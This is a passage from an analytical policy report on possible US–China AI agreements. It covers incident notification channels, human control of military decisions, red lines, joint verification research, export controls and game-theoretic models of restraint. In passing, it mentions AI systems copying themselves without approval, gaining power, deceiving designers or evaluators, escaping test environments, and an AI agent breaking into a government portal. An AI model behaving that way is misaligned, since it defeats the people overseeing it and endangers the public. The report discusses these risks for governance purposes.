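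The US and China already have hotlines, but Karson and Koh think these would work poorly in an AI emergency. Calls between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, and the people who answer may not understand the technical facts. China has also ignored calls when relations were bad, leaving the leaders' hotline unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh would put the new channel in civilian agencies, perhaps the US State Department and China's foreign ministry, supported by technical bodies, and keep it in regular use between emergencies.

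They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition is so strict that the Australian break-in might not have met it. It would prevent a flood of trivial alerts, but it would also give officials little practice with real ones.

A useful notice would need to identify the AI system and its developer, describe what the system was doing and where, state whether anyone had stopped it, and name someone who could answer technical questions. Karson and Koh suggest building a common template from existing incident-reporting frameworks. They would keep the channel to technical facts and leave out questions of blame, intelligence and deliberate attacks by states. This makes the channel easier to accept, but a government could still launch a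 cyberattack and then send a notice calling it an accident. The notice alone wouldn't prove anything, but at best it would give the other government a reason to wait and someone to question.

The governments may also lack the facts to put in a notice. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have reporting laws. In a White House accord, leading companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but they did not commit to reporting them to a regulator or to any deadline. The main US federal centre for testing AI has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million and far fewer domestic models to examine. The Chinese government has wide powers over technology companies but divides those powers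 among several agencies. Many of China's best technical specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's strongest models or internal records.

American companies have since promised somewhat more. On 3 December the White House said that by the end of the month each company in the accord would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, attended the meeting with administration officials. Better monitoring should help companies notice incidents, but the commitments the White House listed don't require companies to report them to the government.

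Karson and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because domestic reporting may take too long to mature. Lee and Hedlin put more weight on fixing domestic reporting first. These aims are partly compatible, since diplomats can negotiate a template while legislators write reporting laws. But the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process", as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts it, unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

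In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the forum where the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical out of it.

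Even a perfect warning channel wouldn't make a dangerous model less likely to exist, and a warning would help little if nobody could stop the system.

### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

States can also promise that a person, not an AI system, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons or military force in general. The aim is to prevent an AI error from starting or widening a war before anyone can correct it.

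Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrow promise of this kind in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's account of the meeting, they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the agreement more broadly, as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems. But the White House's wording would allow AI to analyse satellite data, assess whether missiles were on their way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

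A rule about who makes the final decision doesn't ensure that this person has the time or the information to question the machine's output, and that could matter a great deal in a crisis. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026, Bessent described a much wider understanding. In a television interview the next day, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions, and that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A rule covering any military decision would stop a drone from choosing its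 own target, but a rule covering only the launch of major operations would let a general approve an invasion and leave every later strike to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question and notes that the US administration hasn't answered it.

No written statement after the talks included the understanding on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. China's foreign ministry didn't mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. The United States hadn't published its own account when The Straits Times'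 *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared the day after the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted a week later that neither government had explained how the rule would work or be monitored.

The published statement on nuclear weapons is narrow. Bessent, an American official, described something broader, and Xi may well have agreed to all of it. But without a text, Chinese officials haven't publicly committed themselves to it, and future American officials could describe it differently.

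Clear limits would still be useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without them commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But compliance would be very hard to check, as with any pledge on military AI. The nuclear promise may not need much checking, because neither government wants software to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, it may change little, since both governments might have kept humans in charge without it.

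A more practical step is an agreement between the two armed forces on preventing and handling crises. The Chinese list from September includes a commitment to conclude a memorandum on this as soon as possible. The memorandum would give commanders a way to ask about a suspicious movement before reacting, whether or not AI was involved. None of these measures covers civilian AI, and a company could build an uncontrollable model without working on weapons.

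### Red lines on uses and behaviours

A *red line* is a rule that something must never happen. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, researchers and public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and some senior staff of AI companies. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

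Some of the call's example red lines cover how people use AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others cover what AI systems themselves do, such as copying themselves without permission. The call leaves governments to choose the actual lines, which probably made it easier to sign. Deciding whether a particular system has crossed a line is difficult.

Western and Chinese scientists drafted more specific lines in Beijing in March 2024, at one of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In their version, no AI system should:

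- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

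Governments could disagree about what "substantially" means. Suppose that 5 per cent of untrained people can complete a key laboratory step towards a biological weapon without AI, and 10 per cent can complete it with an AI model's help. The model has doubled their success rate, but 90 per cent still fail. One government could call that a breach while another called it a minor improvement. The difference would also be hard to measure. A trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance, and governments would hesitate to run realistic trials of weapon-making.

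"Approval" is also hard to define. By Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models already lead about a quarter of the company's AI research. If a manager tells thousands of AI agents to find better training methods and they produce one overnight, a developer could say that a human approved the improvement. A strict reading would require a person to approve each change. That would slow the research a great deal, and AI companies would probably resist it.

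The cyberattack line applies to what a system is able to do, so a model could cross it without attacking anyone. The break-in at the Australian portal shows why this is hard to judge. It may not have caused serious financial loss, but an agent that can break into one government's computers might well be able to cause such a loss elsewhere, and proving that would take further tests.

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by banning particular conduct by governments and companies. A government cannot promise that a model will never behave in a certain way, but it can require companies to run agreed tests before release, stop a system that shows a forbidden behaviour and report what happened. A breach would be a failure to test, stop or report, which is much easier to judge. But the line would no longer guarantee what its supporters want, because a company could follow every step and still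 release a model that showed the forbidden behaviour.

Bans on particular uses of AI are easier to define when the user has to act openly. The European Union's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats those with low ratings worse. Such bans protect people's rights but do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

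If states could define and enforce red lines on dangerous AI behaviour, these would address the harm more directly than a compute cap and would allow large models that proved safe. But red lines often depend on evidence from a model that already exists, and they do not limit capabilities that grow steadily without reaching the forbidden level.

### Shared testing, safety research and verification research

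Governments could also work together to make AI safer. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* for parties that pursue agreed goals separately, and *collaboration* for parties that do the work together. The Seoul summit's ministerial statement was an example of coordination. American and British government testers went further and collaborated on examining an OpenAI model.

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technologies before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock to prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt both countries. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting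 the size of such tests in 1974, but it took effect only in 1990, after they had improved the means of checking it. The experiment helped bring the treaty into effect, as did better relations at the end of the Cold War.

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI in general more capable, since some safety methods also improve performance. It could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead. It could expose secrets, for example if the two sides studied AI attacks on power grids and had to describe how their own grids work. And it could give the rival a chance to do damage, perhaps by hiding a flaw in shared software. The table shows how these risks apply to four areas of work.

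| Area | What rivals would work on | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims, such as how much compute a training run used | Hidden flaws that let one side fake compliance; exposure of hardware secrets |
| Protocols | Written procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an incident | Governments using the process to promote standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computing clusters | Use of the same tools to build stronger models; tampering |
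| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities, which could help a rival; exposure of military or security knowledge |

They think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols. A method for proving how much compute a training run used probably doesn't help anyone build a better model, and a protocol can record what both sides already know. To guard against hidden flaws in verification technology, they suggest developing it in public and paying outsiders to find faults. They don't rule out cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. For instance, rivals could test whether models produce biased or false content without revealing much about national security.

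The paper assesses only the risks of cooperation and says it didn't investigate the benefits, so a shared glossary could pass all four tests and still achieve almost nothing. In the formula for comparing agreements, the paper helps estimate the side costs but not the value. Some of the people who wrote it, including Ben Harack and Robert Trager, also work on AI verification, so it isn't surprising that they consider verification promising.

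Verification research also rates highly because a compute treaty would depend on methods that don't yet exist, and each government is more likely to trust a method that its own engineers helped to build and tried to break. The research would still be useful if the treaty took a different form, because governments could use some of the same methods to confirm that a company released the model it had tested. This gives it *option value*, meaning that doing it now keeps a later choice open.

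American and Chinese researchers were working together on AI safety before their governments were. Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, when they overtook the British, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Official cooperation has only begun. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account issued after Shenzhen included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but no joint testing programme followed in the next two weeks.

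Testing practices are easier to share than the tests themselves, because tests for the most dangerous abilities are the hardest to share. Research agreements also leave every company free to ignore the results. A better way of detecting deception in models, for example, reduces risk only if developers use it and act on what they find.

### Cooperation on named catastrophic risks

Governments that disagree about AI in general may still agree that they don't want terrorists to build a biological weapon or criminals to shut down hospitals. An agreement could name a few such disasters and set out what each party would do to prevent them. Governments could require companies to protect powerful models from theft and to delay releasing models that give too much help with weapons. They could also warn each other about groups trying to obtain these models or weapons.

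An agreement on threats from outsiders, such as criminal groups, is narrower than a general set of red lines. Neither the United States nor China gains if a criminal group acquires a powerful model, so each has a reason to cooperate even while they compete. The possible harm is also large. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top of Saeri and colleagues' list of likely catastrophes, though that ranking includes attacks by states, which this kind of agreement would mostly not cover.

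The two governments have discussed the idea. Karson and Koh recount that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would begin talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state groups, probably within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned guardrails that may have covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks. China's list of the September results includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel but no protocol, though the dialogue might still produce one.

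*Open-weight* models would be the hardest issue to settle. A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't undo the release. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a strict release rule would affect Chinese companies most.

Lee and Hedlin suggest that a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia could serve as a template. It sorts models into three zones. Developers may fully release a green-zone model. They release a yellow-zone model in stages, give access only to approved researchers, or keep it on their own servers while they assess the risks. They hold back a red-zone model until a review is complete. Two governments could adopt these categories without agreeing on how much compute anyone may use.

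Someone would still have to decide which zone a model belongs in. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, tests of a model's skill with biological or nuclear weapons can reveal sensitive knowledge, so each government would probably test its own country's models, and the other would have to trust the results. The other government could at least see whether a company had published a model, and could test an open-weight model itself, but it could not see a secret military model.

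Some protections don't involve AI models. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare requested sequences with those of known pathogens. This makes it harder to turn a design into a real virus, whether the design came from a textbook or an AI model. The screening needs constant updating because AI can also help disguise a dangerous sequence. An agreement on DNA screening would require no access to data centres, and laboratories could supply much of the expertise, so it would compete less for the few people who understand AI chips.

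An agreement that names risks in advance covers only those risks. A protocol against terrorist use would do nothing about a model that acted against its developer's wishes inside a well-guarded laboratory. Unlike a compute cap, it also wouldn't give researchers more time to learn how to control such a model.

### Sharing benefits and access

Most countries have no frontier AI companies and few advanced chips. Under a benefit-sharing agreement, countries that have them would offer the others cheap use of models, computing time, training for engineers, or help with applications such as crop forecasting and medical diagnosis. Such an agreement addresses the risk that countries without AI of their own could fall further behind economically and come to depend on a few foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or cut them off.

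China has made sharing the benefits of AI the centre of its multilateral work, mainly through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese companies also offer open-weight models, which a country can run without the developer's permission. But the organisation's published aims don't oblige any member to provide a fixed amount of computing power, so the size of the benefits remains uncertain.

The safety of sharing AI depends greatly on what a country shares. If it gives others access to a model on its own company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Open weights can't be withdrawn, and whoever holds chips can use them for any purpose. If the world divided 1 per cent of its roughly 20 million frontier AI chips among a hundred countries that had none, each would get about 2,000. At $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, a country could reach the draft treaty's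 ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP in under six days, using a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably. A generous chip-sharing programme would therefore make a strict compute cap harder to verify, unless the chips stayed in a few inspected data centres and other countries used them remotely.

Sharing civilian technology can help a state develop weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined, states that accept inspections and give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could set a similar condition by giving members access to advanced models only if they accept limits on training their own. Without such a condition, sharing does almost nothing to restrain frontier AI, though it could still be well worth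 doing for its economic and medical benefits.

### The six compared

The invented example of a notification channel earlier assumed that a year's work would make an agreement more likely. For the US–China channel, that is now out of date, because both governments have agreed to set it up. More work would mainly help it function. If the agreement is certain and the work raises compliance from $c_0$ to $c_1$, the gain is

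$$G = (c_1 - c_0) \times V$$

If reporting laws and trained staff raised compliance with the incident channel from 0.2 to 0.6, and the channel's value were still 5, the gain would be $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, compared with 1.2 for the compute cap in the same example. These numbers are no more reliable than the earlier ones, but they show that the most useful work on an agreement can come after leaders announce it. For the incident channel, a law requiring companies to report would probably do more good than another summit statement.

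The same is not true of military AI, where the governments still need to put Bessent's account in writing, or of red lines, where they haven't chosen the lines. Verification research can start with little agreement. The judgements in the table are rough and apply to agreements that include the United States and China, except for benefit-sharing, which can go ahead without the United States.

| Agreement | What more work could achieve | Value if kept | Likely compliance | Loss if broken, and side costs | Status in December 2026 |
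|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Make an agreed channel function | Modest: fewer accidents mistaken for attacks | Uncertain while companies needn't report | Low; some exposure of secrets | Agreed in writing, not announced as open |
| Human control of military decisions | Turn a spoken understanding into a text | Large harm at stake, but perhaps little change in behaviour | Probably high for nuclear use; nearly impossible to check for other force | A cheat might act faster in war | Nuclear statement from 2024; wider rule only in an official's account |
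| Red lines | Define one or two lines well | Potentially very large | Doubtful without agreed tests | High if a rival secretly crosses a line | No international agreement |
| Safety and verification research | Begin joint projects soon | Modest alone, larger if it makes a later treaty possible | Fairly easy to see | Leaks and hidden flaws | Researchers cooperate; governments expect to exchange testing practices |
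| Named catastrophic risks | Produce a first protocol on non-state groups | Large for the risks it names | Visible for published models, not for secret ones | Low to moderate; slower release of open models | Discussed in May, no published protocol |
| Benefits and access | Add funding and safety conditions | Large economically, small for frontier risk | Recipients can see whether help arrives | Wider misuse; chips harder to track | Under way through China's organisation, size unclear |

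## What the United States, China and other states would accept

A government accepts an agreement when it expects to do better with it than without it. A deal between the United States and China therefore needs terms that leave both countries better off and that neither would gain by breaking. The incident channel met these conditions easily enough for the two governments to endorse it within days of the American proposal, but both are hard to meet with a compute limit.

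### When mutual restraint is stable

Suppose the United States and China can each either restrain their frontier AI or race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. Racing also creates a chance that someone loses control of a very capable AI system, which would inflict a loss of 100 on each country, whoever built the system. That chance is 6 per cent if one country races and 8 per cent if both do. All these numbers are invented. Each cell gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

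| Harm from losing control = 100 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −16, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −16 | −8, −8 |

A country that races alone gets 10 minus an expected loss of 6, which is 4. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 0) or races (−8 instead of −16), and the same is true of China. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both race and get −8 each, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither raced.

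Now suppose both governments fear losing control of AI much more, and put the harm at 250.

| Harm from losing control = 250 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **US races** | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

A country now loses 5 by racing alone, so neither wants to break a deal that the other is keeping. But if one country races, the other does better by racing too (−20 instead of −25). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt* or assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both racing, and which one happens depends on what each government expects of the other. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Checking compliance therefore matters even when both governments sincerely want restraint.

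More generally, let $a$ be the value of the lead, $K$ the harm from losing control, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the chances of losing control when one country or both countries race. Mutual restraint holds without any outside enforcement if

$$q_1 K > a$$

and a country would restrain itself even against a racing rival if

$$(q_2 - q_1) K > a$$

In the example, the first condition is met when the harm exceeds 167, and the second when it exceeds 500. A treaty is most useful between those values. Above 500, each country would slow down even without one.

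Restraint requires both governments to fear the harm, though. If China estimates the harm at 250 and the United States at 100, the United States will race whatever China does, and China's best response is to race too.

A deal can survive with less fear if the parties catch cheats in time to respond. In the first table, a cheat gains 4 in every period before detection, and after the deal collapses it gets −8 in every period instead of 0. Let $\delta$ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one, with $\tau$ again the chance of detection in each period. Cheating doesn't pay if

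$$\tau \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2\delta}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9, a 6 per cent chance of detection is enough. With $\delta$ at 0.5, perhaps because one period's head start could well decide the race, the chance of detection must be at least 50 per cent. With $\delta$ below one third, no inspection is good enough. So someone who expects automated AI research to turn a few months' lead into a decisive one should be pessimistic about a treaty that relies on catching cheats, even if the inspections are excellent.

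### Which table the two governments think they are in

American officials have mostly described the situation in the first table. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was almost saying directly that $q_1 K$ is smaller than $a$. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

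There are some signs of movement towards the second table. Treasury Secretary Bessent has named runaway AI as a risk that needs the leaders' attention. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a Chinese standards committee's latest safety framework lists dangers such as models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is only guidance, and listing a danger doesn't show how much a government worries about it compared with falling behind.

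The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a reason to doubt that talks will make leaders fear AI. It says that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nine months after the crisis the two countries had both a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have no such experience to draw on. They may also take a different lesson from the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when its columnist brought up this history at a meeting in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is only one remark, but it is consistent with a view of arms control as a way for the stronger side to stay ahead.

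In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* argued for talks on pacing based on mutual self-interest rather than trust. The second table only partly supports this, because self-interest keeps each country in the deal only if each believes that the other is frightened too.

### Why a compute limit is harder to accept than a hotline

A hotline doesn't change how strong each country is, but a compute limit has to set how much computing power each may have, and any formula favours some countries over others. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The UN panel's figures for the largest supercomputers imply a ratio of only five to one, so negotiators would first have to agree on what to count. The table starts from 16 units for the United States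 and one for China.

| Rule | US | China | Ratio | Who has more reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds compute | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 | China |
| Each may double its compute | 32 | 2 | 16 to 1 | China |
| Each may add 8 units | 24 | 9 | 2.7 to 1 | United States |
| Same ceiling on every training run | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 | United States, whose extra chips no longer buy larger runs |

A ceiling on training runs is the most even-handed of these in form, but it would restrict the United States most, because the United States could otherwise exceed it by the widest margin. China would also have grounds to object, since American companies would still have far more chips for serving customers and for any research the rule allowed.

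The two sides may also expect different futures. Suppose American officials think the ratio would reach 20 to 1 within three years without an agreement, while Chinese officials think it would fall to 5 to 1. If each side cared only about its relative position, the Americans would reject any fixed ratio below 20 and the Chinese any ratio above 5, so no ratio would suit both. Each side can find evidence for its optimism. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one by Stanford University's measure, and doubts that a country closing the gap so fast would agree to slow down. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, argues that the American lead was widening. If expectations differ this much, a deal needs either a shared fear strong enough to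 outweigh concern about relative position, or a concession in something other than compute.

### China's reasons to refuse

China gave its clearest official reply to the idea of pacing on 14 September 2026. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in an essay for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

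Zhao reads Guo's answer as a response to the framing, and points out that Guo took no position on any particular pacing mechanism. This reading seems right, and it leaves more room for agreement than the headlines suggested. China hasn't officially refused a compute limit, because no government has officially proposed one to it. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society pointed to the difficulty in the same Los Angeles Times report, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute.

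China's law is another obstacle. According to Zhao, most binding duties there apply only when a company offers an AI service to the public. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but independent evaluators have no right to stay in a laboratory while a model is being trained. American law doesn't give them that right either. In both countries, a foreign inspector at a training site would be far more intrusive than any domestic oversight developers now face.

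For these reasons, the Council on Foreign Relations doesn't regard the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a template. Keeping a human in charge of launch decisions didn't require China to give up anything it was trying to build, but a limit on AI development would.

An American offer of chips may win less from China than Americans expect, because China seems to want computing power without a dependence that Washington could exploit later. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* names looser export controls as Beijing's clearest request before the September summit, and adds that Beijing had separately sought relief on high-bandwidth memory. But chips were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing had become less anxious for relief, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). By then the United States had cleared about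 ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but none had received a delivery. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Chinese were "very committed to domestic production", according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*.

### American reasons to refuse

The United States objects that a limit on compute would restrict the area where it is strongest. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead on capital and compute, and China ahead on open models, power generation, the use of AI in government and industry, and popular support for AI. A compute limit would not restrict China's advantages. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, drew the usual conclusion from a lead of six to nine months, that "every month counts".

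ChinaTalk disputes that arithmetic. If American developers held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk also expects the lead to survive limits on compute, so holding back alone may be much less bad for the United States than the −16 in the first table. This is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, but a country that can slow down safely by itself has less need to bargain for a treaty, and Beijing has less reason to accept one that American analysts expect to preserve the American lead.

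American voters are more cautious than most of these officials. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 US adults which of two goals the government should prioritise. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and nine per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The poll predates the incidents of 2026, which probably haven't made people less cautious. But the poll is weak evidence about whether voters would support a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres, because that goes much further than accepting some delay for safety rules.

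### Chips as a bargaining tool

*Issue linkage* means tying agreement on one matter to concessions on another. The United States could in principle relax its chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, which would give China the incentive that a compute deal needs. So far Washington has kept chip controls separate from AI talks. Before the September summit, Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press.

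The United States and China have instead linked chips to minerals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals to American factories. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department strained that understanding by issuing a 132-page rule.

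The rule extends chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give a company based in China, or whose owner is based there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US government measure for chips. The limit also applies across linked data centres, and it covers companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under the same restrictions. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to such a company. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

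The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that twelve million units is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $10^{15}$ operations per second each, those chips would take about 15 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and more than four years to reach $10^{26}$. The rule is therefore a barrier to large Chinese training runs, but it would do little to support a treaty with a low ceiling.

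The rule could still have a large effect on China. The Institute for Progress had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the current share at two-fifths. But much depends on enforcement, and the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies might move their rentals from Malaysia to Virginia.

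Guo said the rule went against the consensus between the two sides and promised "necessary measures". A week later China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China is waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule, and Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. The episode suggests that the United States can tighten controls without immediately doing serious damage to the relationship. However, the United States gained nothing for AI safety in return because it hadn't asked for anything.

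### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", meaning trade restrictions, to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The threat makes refusal worse for China, which would also find mutual terms better than a one-sided freeze.

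In the first payoff table, China gains 4 by racing while the United States restrains itself. A restriction that lowered that payoff by more than 4 would remove China's incentive to race, but the United States would still gain 4 by racing while China restrained itself. A stable deal therefore needs China to have some leverage over the United States, though Americans usually treat such leverage as an obstacle to putting pressure on China. American weapons makers need Chinese rare earths, and the AI boom relies on many Chinese data centre components, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

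The proposal depends on several premises, some more secure than others. One very plausible premise is that China would refuse permanent second place. It denounced the 1963 test ban as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, tested its own bomb a year later, and signed a comprehensive ban only in 1996, after finishing a last series of tests. But China might tolerate an unequal limit for two years if the terms then improved.

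The threat must also hurt China, and for now it would. A shortage of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration usage by May 2026, according to The Standard, and Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. But the United States can only threaten steps it hasn't already taken, and the November rule took some of them. Lifting existing controls is therefore the larger bargaining chip.

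The proposal's weakest point is credibility. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and by December it had approved the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States will relax its controls in return for less than a limit on China's AI industry. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between deal-making and robust enforcement and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path would be bad for the proposal, which needs firm enforcement if China refuses and real relief if it accepts. Relief is also hard to promise, because officials who defend the controls as a way to stay ahead of China would have to explain why they were giving them up.

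The most common objection is that pressure speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency, which removes the leverage behind the threat. Shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after the November rule because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Renting abroad had drawn some of that business away from Chinese factories. Christophe Fouquet, the head of ASML, told Semafor that controls shouldn't "completely frustrate a country" and so lead it to double or triple its own development, a remark quoted in Counterspin's *Lies, Damn lies, and So Long and Thanks for all the Sanctions*. He said ASML had held close to 100 per cent of its market in China for almost 30 years while China had access to its machines. Fouquet has a commercial interest in selling machines, but others without that interest agree at least in part. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*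 found that earlier controls strongly boosted China's drive for self-reliance, though it described their results as patchy and did not call them a failure. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites older export controls that backfired.

GZERO Media replies that China was already building its own chip industry while it could still buy or rent American chips. It kept doing so when Washington reopened sales. According to Tech Trenches, Beijing told companies to pause their H200 orders and steered them to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. So pressure probably brings more money and customers to an effort that would continue anyway and still produces too few chips. American leverage will shrink with or without this pressure. This favours making a threat soon, with a clear demand and a way for China to avoid or end the restrictions,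 over imposing an open-ended embargo. Such an embargo would give China a strong reason to replace American chips and no way to end the restrictions by making an agreement.

### What other states can block or supply

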